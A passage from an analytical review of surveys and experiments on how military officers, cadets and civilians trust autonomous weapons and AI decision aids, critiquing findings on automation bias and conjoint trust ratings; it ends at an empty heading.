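They also give reasons why a controller might have been right to distrust drones at some point before 2015. Some drones had bad radios or carried few weapons. Since 2001, Predator crews had received less than 4% of the training time per flight hour that fighter crews got. CNAS's *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018), another reply to the study, agreed that the study had identified important limitations of drones at the time, but expected troops to learn to trust them. The preference for crewed aircraft may have been partly an accurate judgment of the drones these people knew, so it is a poor guide to what soldiers think of newer ones.

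### The same strike by a person and by a machine

A Dutch study came closer to isolating what people think of autonomy. In *Moral Values Related to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum (2019) surveyed 239 people at the Dutch Ministry of Defence, 149 of them military and the rest civilian staff. Respondents read about a drone protecting a supply convoy near Mosul. The drone detects a car approaching at speed with four people and what look like weapons inside, and identifies the driver as a known insurgent. It attacks, killing all four people in the car and five children playing near the road.

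In one version a human operated the drone. In another the drone was autonomous, and in a third it was autonomous and "independently deliberates between a series of options" before it attacks. The outcome was always the same. Respondents then rated their agreement with a set of statements from 0 to 100, with these average results:

| Statement | Human-operated | Autonomous | Autonomous, deliberating |
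|---|---|---|---|
| The drone can be trusted to take the correct actions in the future | 41 | 30 | 30 |
| The actions of the drone worry me | 53 | 67 | 72 |
| The actions of the drone respect human dignity | 36 | 28 | 24 |
| The drone is to blame for the action | 23 | 15 | 18 |

The trust statement is a prediction, so it is closer to a belief about capability than anything in the Australian deployment question. People expected the autonomous drone to perform worse in future, even though it had performed the same as the human-operated one. Describing it as a machine that weighs its options did not raise their trust.

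Still, "correct" can mean accurate or morally right. Someone who thinks no machine should decide to kill will not expect one to act correctly, however good its sensors are. The lower ratings for human dignity suggest that moral views played some part. Both kinds of drone matched respondents' expectations equally well, which perhaps suggests the same thing. If respondents had thought the autonomous drone less competent, they might have found its mistake less surprising.

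*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) cites earlier work by Verdiesen to claim that service members defer uncritically to machines. The military respondents' average trust rating of 30 out of 100 doesn't look like deference, although they had just read about the deaths of five children. In a separate study with the same stories, 294 civilians recruited online trusted the two kinds of drone about equally, at 40 to 43 points. Verdiesen and colleagues warn against comparing the two groups directly. They also call the work exploratory because they had not tested whether their statements measured what they were supposed to.

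### What soldiers expect AI to be good and bad at

Engineers who build weapons at the US Army's Armaments Center have asked soldiers the most direct questions about capability. For *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave questionnaires to more than 130 soldiers, most of them American, between December 2023 and September 2024. Many filled them in straight after field exercises. In one questionnaire, 88 people wrote in their own words about lethal autonomous weapons.

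The soldiers surveyed expected autonomous weapons to make units deadlier, help soldiers survive and reduce their workload. They were less confident that the weapons could move around the battlefield or provide security. They worried about malfunctions, weather, battery life and lost connections, and thought the machines would adapt badly to the unexpected. They did not regard the weapons as possible teammates or "battle buddies", so few seem to have made the mistake of assuming that a machine would understand what they meant, as a comrade would. Some said they would never use one, while others would accept AI decisions at every step from identifying a target to attacking it.

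These beliefs are fairly sober and resemble what soldiers might say about a new truck. Mezzacappa and colleagues similarly note that soldiers judge the weapon as a whole and not its AI separately. This matters for human control because an operator who expects the battery to fail may watch the battery instead of the target labels.

In their written answers, the soldiers also wanted the weapon to tell friend from foe at least 90% of the time, and some wanted 100% accuracy for friendly forces and civilians. In a separate questionnaire, 22 people said how much confidence an AI would have to report before they acted on its output, and the average answer was between 70% and 80%. These standards may conflict, because if the software's confidence scores are accurate, an identification it gives at 75% confidence is wrong one time in four. But the questionnaire covered several stages of an attack,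 and 75% may be enough for deciding to take a closer look. It's also possible that some soldiers treat a reported 75% as a pass mark without considering how often the software would be wrong. The sample is too small to tell which explanation is right.

To be persuaded, those who would have to make the decisions wanted to use the weapon themselves in many difficult conditions or, failing that, to hear from soldiers who had. They also wanted to see its past success and failure rates and the results of tests by disinterested outsiders.

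Finnish officers set similar conditions for decision support. *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence* (Turunen and Keinonen, European Conference on Cyber Warfare and Security, 2026) reports surveys of students on Finland's general staff course in 2023 and 2025. Officers at this level typically have ten to fifteen years of service. The 134 respondents, 69% of those invited, rated their agreement with six statements, and about two-thirds added comments.

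One survey statement was that the officers could rely directly on an AI-generated "common operational picture", the shared view of the battlefield from which a headquarters works. Many wrote that they could do so only if the system had been tested enough, had proved reliable in practice and worked in a way they could understand. Some thought AI would make fewer mistakes than a single human. Others had little trust in it at present but expected to trust it more later. These comments are about reliability, and they suggest that the officers would adjust their trust if they were given evidence of how reliable the system is.

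Another statement was that advanced AI could manage limited military operations independently, including giving orders to soldiers. The comments on this statement were largely about responsibility. Many officers insisted that a human must decide when lives are at stake, and one suggestion was that AI might give orders to autonomous systems but not to people. Turunen and Keinonen sum up the officers' position as support for AI with a human on the loop, but in many of the comments officers asked for a human to have the last word, which is closer to a human in the loop.

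The officers became more supportive of AI between the two rounds. In 2025, most answers to a statement about restricting AI to routine data collection and monitoring favoured using it as widely as possible. The officers argued that limits would only give an adversary the advantage. They could hold that view even if they thought AI was unreliable, so the change doesn't show that they had come to think it more accurate.

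Evidence from other countries adds little about soldiers' beliefs about machine capability. Lushenko reports that Miron and colleagues (2025) studied senior British officers at the Joint Services Command and Staff College and identified a set of factors that shaped their attitudes to AI in tactical, operational and strategic decisions. These factors largely matched those in Lushenko's own experiments on American officers, which varied how the military uses AI, the results, and who oversees it. He also cites Lee and Zo (2017) when discussing the people who test, field and manage military AI. According to the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, studies of Australian and South Korean soldiers' attitudes to AI are mostly descriptive and do not address the trust that working with a machine requires.

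### What an unwilling answer can mean

The surveys differ in how close they came to asking what a machine can do.

| Survey | Answers collected | Respondents | Machine | Closest question to a belief about capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macdonald and Schneider | 2014–15 | About 450 US controllers and observers | Remotely piloted drones | Which aircraft they preferred in each situation |
| Galliott and Wyatt | 2019 | About 800 Australian trainee officers | Robots at four levels of autonomy | Importance of accuracy and safety; perceived capabilities |
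| Verdiesen and colleagues | By 2019 | 239 Dutch ministry staff, 149 of them military | Human-operated and autonomous drones | Whether the drone will act correctly in future |
| Mezzacappa and colleagues | 2023–24 | Over 130 soldiers, mostly American | Autonomous weapons and other robots | Expected strengths and weaknesses |
| Turunen and Keinonen | 2023 and 2025 | 134 Finnish officers | AI for command and decision support | Whether they could rely on an AI-generated picture |

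Suppose two trainees both say they are unwilling to deploy beside an armed robot. One thinks it will mistake one civilian in five for a fighter. The other thinks it will make fewer mistakes than his own platoon, but believes that a machine should never decide who dies. Both give the same answer in the survey. Good test results might change the first trainee's mind but would not change the second's. The two could also behave differently as supervisors with a veto. The first would look hard for misidentified civilians, while the second might veto every attack or refuse the job.

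A trainee's willingness to serve beside the robot is just as ambiguous. He may think the robot is accurate, prefer that it go through the door before him, or expect to be ordered to serve with it anyway. Galliott and Wyatt argue that if a lieutenant doesn't trust a robot, the platoon will probably ignore it or leave it behind, regardless of doctrine. This prediction is reasonable, but the survey did not include observations of any platoons.

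Another limitation is that the Australians surveyed were trainees, not operators. Most were too young to have commanded anyone, and any who had never seen a sensor fail in the field had to get their ideas about sensors from other sources. Galliott and Wyatt defend surveying trainees because these officers will have to bring autonomous systems into service. They recommend a follow-up with experienced sergeants and other long-serving soldiers, who influence how a unit treats its equipment. The Australian trainees in the later checkpoint experiment were at least reacting to labels on a screen rather than a one-sentence description.

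The surveys also differ in what they mean by "autonomous". Verdiesen and colleagues define an autonomous weapon as one whose attack nobody can stop after launch, which excludes a gun whose human supervisor can veto its attacks. Galliott and Wyatt's level-four robot sets its own tasks. Mezzacappa and colleagues concede that their questions should have separated semi-autonomous from fully autonomous weapons. They want future surveys to ask about specific weapons that soldiers have handled, or at least seen demonstrated, so that the answers depend less on "abstract theoretical speculations". Otherwise, two soldiers may give the same answer when one is thinking of a missile-defence gun and the other of the Terminator.

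Researchers could measure soldiers' beliefs about capability much more directly by asking for numerical estimates. They could show soldiers a particular system, ask how many of the next 100 people it labels as armed will be unarmed, at noon and at dusk, and compare the answers with test results. They could separately ask whether soldiers would object to the weapon even if it never made a mistake. Mezzacappa and colleagues asked how accurate a weapon must be before soldiers would accept it. The answers are useful to engineers, but a soldier can demand 100% accuracy without knowing whether a particular weapon achieves 60% or 99%.

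## Survey experiments that vary the weapon described

The Australian survey bundled several features into its level-four robot. To separate such features, a researcher can run a conjoint experiment, in which each feature of a weapon varies at random and people rate many combinations. Paul Lushenko, an army officer who teaches at the US Army War College, has used this method with American officers and cadets.

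### How a conjoint experiment works

Suppose a soldier reads these two descriptions:

- Weapon A is a ground robot that misidentifies one person in 50. It fires only when a soldier approves, and an international agreement regulates its use.
- Weapon B is a drone that misidentifies one person in ten. It picks and attacks targets by itself, and no special rules apply to it.

He rates his trust in A at 4 out of 5 and in B at 2. The gap could come from the missing soldier, the higher error rate, the lack of rules or a dislike of drones.

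If hundreds of soldiers each rate several descriptions, and a computer picks every feature at random, the weapons that fire by themselves will include about the same proportions of drones, accurate weapons and regulated weapons as those that wait for approval. If the weapons that fire by themselves then get an average rating of 3.0 and those that wait get 3.4, the difference, apart from chance, must come from the need for approval.

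Researchers call this difference, here 0.4, the feature's average marginal component effect. A feature's marginal mean is the average rating of all the descriptions that share it, such as the 3.0 for weapons that fire by themselves. Both are averages over people as well as weapons, so if half the soldiers trust drones more than ground robots and the other half trust them less by the same amount, the effect of being a drone is zero, even though every soldier's trust depends on it.

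Lushenko showed respondents one description at a time and asked for a rating from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust), whereas many conjoint surveys show two descriptions side by side and ask which one the respondent prefers. He then converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, so each step on the original scale is worth 0.25 and the midpoint is 0.5.

### What moved the officers' trust

In October 2023, nearly 100 officers at the Army War College in Pennsylvania and the Naval War College in Rhode Island each rated nine scenarios, which gave Lushenko more than 800 ratings. Most of the officers were between 36 and 55, and the US military picks its generals and admirals from people like them. They had to imagine a large war in which US Army forces adopt a new AI-enabled technology against an adversary of similar strength. Nine features of the technology varied:

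- its platform (ground, air or space)
- its purpose (strikes, or non-lethal work such as collecting intelligence, relaying communications and protection)
- its precision (moderate, substantial or maximum)
- its autonomy (manual, mixed or full)
- the number of civilian casualties, starting at 0–2
- the number of friendly soldiers saved, also starting at 0–2
- its contribution to the mission (low, medium or high)
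- its regulation (none, American or international)
- another country that had adopted it (China, Russia, Turkey, France, Israel or Saudi Arabia)

Lushenko gives these effects on trust:

| Change in the description | Effect on trust (0 to 1 scale) | Average trust after the change |
|---|---|---|
| From strikes to intelligence collection | +0.07 | 0.68 |
| From strikes to protection | +0.05 | 0.66 |
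| From mixed control to full autonomy | −0.09 | 0.59 |
| From moderate to maximum precision | +0.11 | 0.70 |
| From 0–2 civilian casualties to the highest number | −0.31 | 0.47 |
| From medium to high contribution to the mission | +0.05 | 0.67 |
| From no regulation to international regulation | +0.09 | 0.67 |

Civilian casualties affected trust the most. The highest number lowered it by more than one point on the five-point scale, while every other change in the table moved it by less than half a point. One officer wrote that he would distrust any system that could kill one or two thousand civilians to save at most two soldiers, but would accept civilian deaths if the system saved at least as many Americans.

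In an article for the Modern War Institute, Lushenko concludes that service members can be sceptical of working with AI, though their average rating of fully autonomous systems was slightly on the trusting side of neutral, at 0.59, or about 3.4 out of 5. That average includes systems that only relay messages or collect intelligence. With three levels of autonomy and at least four purposes, no more than about one scenario in twelve described a fully autonomous system that carries out strikes, so only about 70 of the ratings concern anything like an autonomous weapon. Lushenko estimates the effect of combining full autonomy with strikes at −0.12, and chance alone would produce an effect that large less than one time in 100.

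The officers trusted systems with mixed control most, at 0.68, followed by manually operated systems and then fully autonomous ones. This is consistent with the officers seeing some value in letting the machine do part of the work.

The officers' ratings suggest that they preferred some regulation to none. On average, they trusted systems under American regulation almost as much as those under international regulation (0.66 against 0.67), and the difference was not statistically significant. Lushenko emphasises international regulation, however, and some officers wrote that they preferred it to American rules.

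Neither the platform nor which other country had adopted the technology made a clear difference. The country may still have affected officers in opposite ways. Some felt less confident when an adversary had the same technology, and one reasoned that China might also have developed ways to counter it. Others may have thought that a technology good enough for China must work.

Some of the smaller effects may be due to chance. Lushenko counts a result as significant if chance would produce it less than one time in ten, while many researchers require one in twenty. He made more than 20 comparisons, so about two would pass his test even if no feature mattered. The effect of protection (+0.05) passes only at this looser threshold, as does his finding that officers who wanted Congress to authorise military AI trusted it more. The effects of precision and full autonomy are much less likely to be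 due to chance. Lushenko also showed officers the same scenario before and after the nine others, and their two answers agreed 87% of the time, so they weren't answering at random.

### The battlefield and the war room

Lushenko has published the officer experiment twice. The January 2024 Modern War Institute article describes it as a study of trust in AI on the battlefield. *AI, trust, and the war room*, the 2026 paper with the full results, describes it as a study of trust in AI for strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate a crisis.

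The two publications almost certainly draw on the same respondents. Both describe a survey at the same two colleges in the same month, with nine features, nine scenarios per officer and the same rating scale. They also quote the same comments, including one from an officer who wanted more than 95% accuracy from "strike systems without a human to hold accountable". The 2026 paper is therefore a fuller analysis of the first experiment and doesn't independently confirm its results.

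The scenario quoted in the paper doesn't mention strategic decisions either. The officers read about a technology that army forces use in a war, including its casualties and its contribution to the mission. Lushenko argues that their attitudes probably carry over from tactics to strategy because their work requires them to connect the two, and he invites anyone who disagrees to repeat the survey with scenarios about deterrence or ending a war. Until someone does, the results are better evidence about equipment in the field than about software that advises a president.

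### Cadets and misidentification

In November 2023, Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains American students to become officers, and collected more than 4,000 ratings. The cadets trusted the AI systems more than the officers did. They were also more willing to work with less precise systems, which misidentify more targets, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission.

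A cadet who reads that a system often misidentifies targets and still gives it a 4 knows it is imprecise but accepts the errors for the sake of winning. If he supervised the system and could veto its strikes, he might let doubtful ones go ahead even if he knew the exact error rate.

The cadets may still object to civilian deaths. The experiment varied precision and civilian casualties separately, so a cadet could read about an imprecise system that killed almost no civilians and helped to win the war, and reasonably infer that its errors did little harm. Some of the imprecise systems only collected intelligence, and in that role somebody can often correct a false identification before anyone shoots. The officers' answers are clearer about civilian deaths, because their trust fell when a system killed more than about 20 civilians, however much it contributed to the mission.

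Lushenko writes that misplaced optimism, a common explanation for young people's trust in AI, does not account for the cadets' answers. However, the survey was poorly suited to detecting such optimism. Overly optimistic people overestimate AI's accuracy, but the cadets did not have to estimate it because each scenario told them how precise the system was. Cadets and senior officers also differ in age, rank and combat experience, and the survey cannot show which of these explains the gap in their answers.

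### Approving systems without trusting them

Lushenko ran a separate experiment in the same month and at the same colleges as the officer survey, and reported it in *AI and the future of warfare* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2023). Each officer read one of five descriptions of an AI-enhanced military technology. Four descriptions combined a level of decision (tactical or strategic) with a type of oversight (human or machine), and the fifth, the baseline, specified neither. The officers then rated their trust in the technology and their support for it, each from 1 to 5.

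Officers' trust was 18.8% lower than in the baseline group when the AI made strategic decisions under machine oversight, and 10.5% lower when it helped with strategic decisions under human oversight. Only the 18.8% difference was statistically significant in both of Lushenko's analyses. Support was highest for tactical decisions under machine oversight, where officers supported the technology significantly more than they trusted it.

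Lushenko calls this a "trust paradox". He used the term earlier in *Exploring the artificial intelligence "Trust paradox"*, a 2023 study with Kreps, George and colleagues, to describe people being more willing to use an AI technology than to trust it. That study surveyed the American public about armed drones, surgery, police surveillance, self-driving cars and social media moderation. In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, a War College podcast with the philosophers Rob Sparrow and Adam Henschke, Lushenko says he suspects that senior officers have learned to support systems they don't trust because military leaders describe AI as game-changing.

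A less worrying explanation is that an officer can sensibly want an unreliable robot if the alternative is to send a soldier, or if adversaries already have one. Either way, he supports the machine but wouldn't rely on it without checking, which is roughly how a careful supervisor should behave.

A gap between average support and average trust also doesn't show how many officers approve of a system they distrust. For example, if half of them rate a system 4 for both support and trust, and the other half rate it 3 (neutral) for support and 2 for trust, average support is 3.5 and average trust is 3. Yet none of the officers who distrust the system support adopting it.

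The description with the largest gap, tactical decisions under machine oversight, may not have made officers think of an autonomous weapon. Lushenko calls this arrangement "minotaur warfare", after the monster with a bull's head on a man's body, because the machine directs and the humans fight. An officer could have pictured software that tells a platoon where to go. This may partly explain why support was highest for this description, although full autonomy in strikes lowered trust in the conjoint experiment. The results may also differ because one concerns support and the other trust.

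Even so, the gap could weaken human control in practice, because the officer who approves a weapon is seldom the person who supervises it. A colonel may approve a gun's targeting software while privately doubting its labels. His doubts protect civilians only if he acts on them, for example by asking for more tests or warning the gunner. If he says nothing, the gunner may assume from the approval that the labels are reliable.

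Officers who feared that the US would fall behind other countries trusted AI more, and those with more education trusted it less. Lushenko did not assign these factors at random, so they may not have caused the differences in trust. Officers who worry about an arms race, for example, may simply think highly of AI. The conjoint experiment did randomly vary which other country had the technology, and this made no clear difference to trust.

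*Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024), by Lushenko and Sparrow, questions the common assumption that junior personnel will readily trust AI. On the podcast, Lushenko says he and Sparrow found that cadets could be trained to trust minotaur warfare about as much as they already trust AI in strategic decisions. Whether such training is desirable depends on how trustworthy the machine is. Henschke points out that a person's trust in a system is different from the system's trustworthiness, and Sparrow points out that people who grow up with a technology may become less critical of it without understanding it any better. Training that raises every cadet's trust makes that trust more accurate only among those who started out trusting too little.

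### How civilians compare

In January 2026, Jungherr and colleagues asked civilians in nine countries how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, ranging from analysing satellite images to a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention. The autonomous system was the least popular use in every country, but its average rating was below the midpoint of the seven-point scale only in the United Kingdom (3.89). Like the American officers, these civilians were wary of full autonomy but did not reject it outright.

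Jungherr and colleagues also measured moral objections by asking people whether they agreed, for example, that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Those who agreed with such statements were less supportive of the autonomous system, but the belief that AI benefits society was about four times as strong a predictor of support. People who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of military AI. They may think their own side must have a technology this powerful, so a soldier who says AI is dangerous may not oppose using it.

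Other surveys suggest that civilians and officers respond differently to some facts. Lushenko writes that Kreps and colleagues found that regulation did not affect public support for AI. Among the officers, though, regulation raised trust about as much as full autonomy lowered it. Lushenko also cites a finding by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka that misidentified targets reduced Americans' approval of autonomous weapons more than any other factor.

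### Facts that change trust and beliefs that are wrong

The officers' average trust rose from 0.59 at moderate precision to 0.62 at substantial and 0.70 at maximum precision. This suggests that briefing officers on accurate test results would move their trust in the right direction, provided they believed the results. These averages don't show what the officers think of the systems they already have.

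One officer might believe that current targeting software mislabels one person in 100, and another that it mislabels one in three. If both read about an imaginary system with maximum precision and rate it 4, the survey will not record their disagreement, although at least one of them is badly wrong about current software.

Beliefs about capability may still have affected some ratings. Full autonomy lowered trust even though the experiment varied precision separately from autonomy. Some officers may have doubted that a machine would stay precise without a human monitoring it. Others objected regardless of how well it performed, including one who wrote that he would "never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is". The ratings don't show which of these reasons lowered an officer's trust.

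The ratings also probably don't measure trust as Lushenko defines it, which is a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. A system that kills 1,000 civilians every time its commander uses it could still meet that standard of reliability. Since casualties had the largest effect, many officers were probably rating how acceptable the system was. The effect of regulation also suggests this, although some officers may have assumed that a regulated system had passed more tests.

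The survey would come much closer to measuring beliefs if researchers left precision out of the description and asked officers to estimate it. They could still vary the other features to learn which ones officers take as signs of accuracy. If officers expected more errors from fully autonomous systems, or fewer from internationally regulated ones, researchers could check these expectations against the test records of real weapons.

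The existing results also come from a narrow group. Lushenko acknowledges that his officers were a convenience sample and do not represent the US military. Each officer gave nine ratings, which makes the averages more precise, but the averages still reflect fewer than 100 people. All of the officers and cadets were American, and, as Lushenko also points out, none was short of sleep or under fire.

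The respondents also did not have to act on their ratings. To see how people act, researchers have to give them advice they can follow or reject, as Kahn and colleagues did at West Point.

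## Identification tasks in which people receive AI advice

The West Point cadets performed a task that two of the researchers had already given to members of the public. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked about 9,000 adults to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones, gave them advice, and recorded whether they changed their answers. The participants came from the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and Australia, and the survey ran in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The task imitates decision support and did not involve a weapon.

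### How the task works

Participants learn to recognise the two kinds of aircraft by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. The task then runs as follows:

1. The participant identifies five aircraft for practice, with no time limit and nothing hidden, and learns each time whether the answer was right.
2. Ten test rounds follow, with 10 or 7 seconds to look at each aircraft. In the first five, parts of the aircraft are obscured but the participant can still work out the answer. In the last five, one of the three features is completely hidden.
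3. The participant answers "friendly" or "enemy".
4. A "team member" recommends an answer. This adviser is either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and either "has undergone extensive testing and training" or is "still undergoing testing".
5. The participant sees the first answer again and can keep it or change it.

In about one round in nine the team "cannot reach" the participant, who gets no advice and no chance to change the answer.

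A computer randomly chose the adviser, the description and whether the advice was correct. The advice was therefore wrong about half the time, no better than guessing on a question with two possible answers. The algorithm described as extensively tested was no more accurate than the one described as still in testing, but participants could not tell this from the descriptions.

On average, participants identified 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, only slightly more than the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by switching to the answer of an algorithm he believes is well tested, so switching in this experiment wasn't necessarily a mistake, even when the advice was wrong.

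Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. They switched most often when the advice came from a well-tested human analyst, but when the adviser was still in testing, they switched more often for the AI than for the human. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may prefer even an unfinished algorithm to a partly trained person. Participants who got every practice aircraft wrong switched after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got all five right.

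### The curve

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who know nothing about AI to be wary of it. They expected people who know a little to think they understand it and rely on it too much, and people who know a lot to understand its limits and rely on it about as much as it deserves. They call this pattern a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little skill or knowledge overrate what they have.

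To test this, they gave each participant an "AI background" score between 0 and 1. Two-fifths of the score came from how much the person had heard or read about AI, two-fifths from experience with programming and everyday AI applications, and one-fifth from a two-question quiz. They gave the quiz less weight because only 25 of the 9,016 participants got both questions completely right.

People with no AI background changed their answers in 20% of the rounds with AI advice. This share rises to 25% as the score increases, then falls to 16% at the highest scores. Familiarity with AI alone shows a larger rise, from 19% to 29%, before a fall to 22%. The patterns for experience (20%, 25%, 18%) and quiz knowledge (22%, 25%, 16%) are similar to the one for the overall score.

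Most of the participants are on the left of this graph. Half scored below 0.2 and three-quarters below about 0.31. The line comes from an equation in which a background score of *x* changes the log-odds of switching (a measure that rises and falls with the probability) by

1.289*x* − 1.547*x*²

This is largest when *x* is 1.289 ÷ (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. For at least three-quarters of the participants, then, the equation predicts more switching with more AI background, and the decline depends on the remaining quarter or fewer. The equation reaches 16% only at a score of 1, which is an extrapolation because the highest score in the summary of the data is 0.86. At that score it gives about 19%, almost the same as for people with no AI background.

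The raw averages peak near a score of 0.2, then fall, and level off above 0.31. They support the idea that switching declines at some point, but in these averages the most suggestible people are in the middle of the sample, while the equation places them near the top.

A significant squared term, like the *x*² above, also doesn't in general establish that a line rises and then falls, because it can appear when a line rises steeply and then flattens out (Simonsohn, 2017, *Two-lines*). *Two Lines*, a journal article on the same method, reports that testing for a squared term can in some circumstances find a false hump or trough every time. It recommends fitting one straight line to the low scores and another to the high ones, and checking whether they slope in opposite directions.

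Horowitz and Kahn counted every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so even a clear hump in the rate of switching would not measure over-reliance. A group that switches 25% of the time may be gullible or good at recognising its own mistakes.

One result in the appendix separates switches that corrected a mistake from those that replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Among people who did poorly during practice, about 50% of switches by those with the least AI background were corrections, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most. This is better evidence than the curve that people who know more about AI use its advice better. However, people with more AI background may also differ in other ways, such as how carefully they looked at the aircraft.

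### Overconfidence about AI and about oneself

Testing the Dunning-Kruger explanation would also require measuring how much people *think* they know about AI. Horowitz and Kahn asked people about their exposure to AI and tested their knowledge of it, but someone can read about AI every day without believing they understand it. So the hump, if there is one, could have another cause. For example, people who have used a good translation program may have learned that software is often right.

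He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, directly measured overconfidence about the task rather than about AI. They gave 249 people logic questions with AI advice and compared how well people thought they had done with how well they had actually done. Those who overrated themselves relied on the AI too little. This is consistent with Horowitz and Kahn, since overrating his understanding of the software pushes a person to rely on it more, while overrating his own eyesight pushes him to rely on it less. Knowing that an operator is overconfident is therefore not enough to predict whether he will trust a machine too much.

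The claim at the other end of the curve, that ignorance makes people wary, is also doubtful. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Those Who Know Less About AI are More Likely to Adopt It*, found that consumers who understood AI less were more willing to use it because it seemed magical to them, even though they often thought it was less capable than better-informed people did. Adopting a product is different from taking its advice about an aircraft, but the finding casts some doubt on any theory in which people rely on a machine because they think it is good.

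Horowitz and Kahn have reasonable evidence that AI background is related to how often people switch their answers, but weak evidence that a little knowledge makes people rely on AI too much.

### The cadets and the public

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to West Point cadets taking a compulsory course in international relations. They invited 529 cadets, and 236 completed it. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

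Either result was plausible beforehand. Officers who feel they must decide quickly might hand decisions over to a machine, and few of them have technical training in AI. But West Point teaches all its cadets something about AI, and cadets know they may one day use it in combat.

The cadets were less likely than the public to make a mistake by following the AI's advice. In the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against the aircraft's features, Kahn and colleagues put automation bias at 3.9% for cadets and 9.0% for the public. They also give predicted rates of 8.3% and 18.2% for what seems to be the same behaviour. Both pairs are correct, but they are shares of different totals.

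The lower pair of rates covers all the easier rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. Each person had five easier rounds, and the AI gave advice in about four-ninths of them, so 236 cadets should have produced about 524 such rounds and 702 civilians about 1,560, close to the published totals of 516 and 1,592. The advice was right in half of these rounds, so nobody could follow wrong advice in them, and including them lowers the rate. The higher pair comes from a statistical model of the rounds with wrong advice, adjusted for differences between the groups such as age and sex.

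Even the higher pair of rates includes rounds in which the AI's wrong advice could not mislead people because their first answer was already wrong. For example, a cadet who has called a friendly aircraft an enemy already agrees with the AI when it makes the same mistake. Among people whose first answer was right, the rate would be roughly 10% for cadets and 35% for the public, if first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as during practice (77% for cadets and 52% for the public).

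| Share of rounds in which people switched to a wrong AI answer | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| All easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Easier rounds with wrong AI advice (model) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Easier rounds in which wrong AI advice contradicted a right first answer (estimate) | about 10% | about 35% |

The cadets did at least twice as well on every measure. The evidence rests on only 20 errors by cadets, but chance would produce a gap this large only about one time in 90, according to a model that accounts for several rounds coming from the same person.

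Human control depends on the share of the AI's errors that cadets would let through, which none of these rates measures. A cadet who starts with the same wrong answer as the AI and keeps it counts as having rejected wrong advice. If cadets were as accurate as in practice (77%), they would have started with the wrong answer in 23% of the rounds with wrong advice. They switched to it in about another 8%, so roughly 31% of the AI's wrong identifications would have stood. In most of those cases, the cadet would have misread the aircraft himself rather than deferred to the machine.

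### Algorithm aversion that may be agreement

Kahn and colleagues expected cadets to show less algorithm aversion than the public, but report almost the same amount in both groups, 44.4% against 45.1%. They conclude that both groups were much more likely to reject correct advice than to accept incorrect advice.

These figures are also shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice. The advice was right in only about half of those rounds, so 44% or 45% of the total means that people "rejected" correct advice about nine times in ten. That is hard to believe, given how readily the public switched. The figures are probably this high because Kahn and colleagues counted advice as followed only if a person switched to it. A cadet who correctly answered "enemy", got the same advice from the AI and kept his answer seems to have been counted as averse to the algorithm.

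If so, we can conclude little from the near-tie between the groups. Cadets' first answers were probably right more often than the public's, so more of their 229 cases of "aversion" would be harmless agreement. They may therefore have rejected correct advice less often than the public when it contradicted their first answer. We can't settle this from the published totals, but we could with a count of only the rounds in which the advice and the first answer differed.

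Even that count would include people who were confident in a wrong answer. "Aversion" also fits this experiment badly, because ignoring an adviser that is right half the time is a good policy for a cadet who is right three times in four.

### What the cadets believed about AI

The cadets paid attention to how well tested an adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6% when it was still in testing. The public hardly distinguished between the two (11.7% and 11.4%). Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference to the cadets. (These rates come from a comparison in which cadets switched 6.5% of the time overall and the public 11.6%. The paper's summary tables have 14% and 23%. The cadets switched about 60% as often as the public in both.)

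Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The cadets responded sensibly, since testing usually improves a system, but here the tested adviser was no better than the untested one, so responding to the description could not make them more accurate. The experiment measured how far cadets believe what they are told about testing. That belief will help them if the army describes its systems accurately, but if a program office exaggerates its test results, officers who heed them will be easier to mislead than people who ignore them.

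The survey also asked whether AI in general, not just the software in the task, is on balance more accurate than humans. Among the public, agreement exceeded disagreement by 26.6 percentage points, while among cadets disagreement exceeded agreement by 6.9 points. Cadets were also more likely than the public to call AI dangerous but less likely to call it sinister, which suggests that they worried about its errors and not its motives.

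The cadets' belief that AI was less accurate may be partly a result of the task, so it may not explain why they resisted wrong advice. They answered the question about accuracy after the ten rounds, in which about half the AI's advice had been wrong. Cadets who could identify the aircraft were in a good position to notice the errors, unlike those who were guessing.

A combined score for seven statements about AI, including the one about accuracy, did not predict who followed wrong advice. Cadets and the public had nearly the same average score (0.61 and 0.59), because the cadets' enthusiasm for AI's benefits offset their doubts about its accuracy. Analysing the accuracy question separately would better test whether this belief affects behaviour.

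On the knowledge quiz, 33 of the 236 cadets (14%) got both questions completely right. The cadets' average score was 0.53, compared with 0.27 for the matched civilians. One question asked them to pick the true statements about AI from a list, such as that machine learning is a type of AI. The other asked for the types of AI, with "Supervised, Unsupervised and Reinforcement Learning" as the right answer. A cadet can know these terms without knowing that software may misidentify an aircraft whose tail is in shadow.

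### Whether education explains the gap

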